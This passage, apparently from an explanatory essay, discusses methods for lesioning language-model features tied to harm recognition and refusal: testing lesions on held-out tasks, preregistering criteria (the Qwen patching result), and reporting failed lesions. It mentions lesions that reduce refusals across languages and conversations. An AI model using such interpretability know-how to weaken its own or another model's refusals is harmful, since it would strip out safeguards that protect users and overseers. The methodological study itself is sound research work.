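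Testing a lesion on new tasks helps researchers avoid a different error, mistaking a real but narrow effect for a broad one. A lesion chosen because it stops a model from answering "Could this user prompt cause harm?" may affect only that question. If it damages harm recognition, the model should also do worse at choosing the more dangerous of two requests or explaining what could go wrong. Likewise, a lesion chosen because it reduces refusals of short English requests should also reduce refusals in long conversations and in other languages if it damages refusal in general.

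Held-out tests can show whether a lesion affects an ability or only one measure of it, though they can't rule out every consequence of searching, as the example of 10,000 features without modules showed.

Researchers who preregister a study record their hypotheses and criteria before seeing the results, which limits their freedom to reinterpret an awkward outcome. Reblitz-Richardson published preregistered criteria with dated amendments, and under those criteria the Qwen patching result was "indeterminate". When the data were repeatedly resampled, 44% of the samples supported the reading that Qwen uses moral content broadly, and only 0.6% supported the reading that it uses harm alone. Without criteria fixed in advance, it would have been easy to report Qwen as a second model like Llama.

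To test for a double dissociation, researchers could specify in advance the model, both lesions, their depth and strength, and the tasks. They would also need to say how large a loss counts as impairment and how small a change counts as sparing, since a real loss may not be statistically significant on a short test. With only 48 questions, for example, a loss of several percentage points could easily go undetected.

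A study should also report how many lesions failed, a count that Goldberg found missing from studies of patients. The aphasia study gives this count for nine search methods, each tried on the same 42 combinations of model, task and target. The best method succeeded in 38 and the worst in two. A reader who saw only those two successes would not know that the method had failed in the other 40.

Researchers studying refusal could do the same by publishing results for harm judgments and both kinds of refusal for every lesion they tried, including those that impaired everything or nothing. Readers could then see whether a double dissociation came from a large group of similar lesions or from two extremes in a continuous range.
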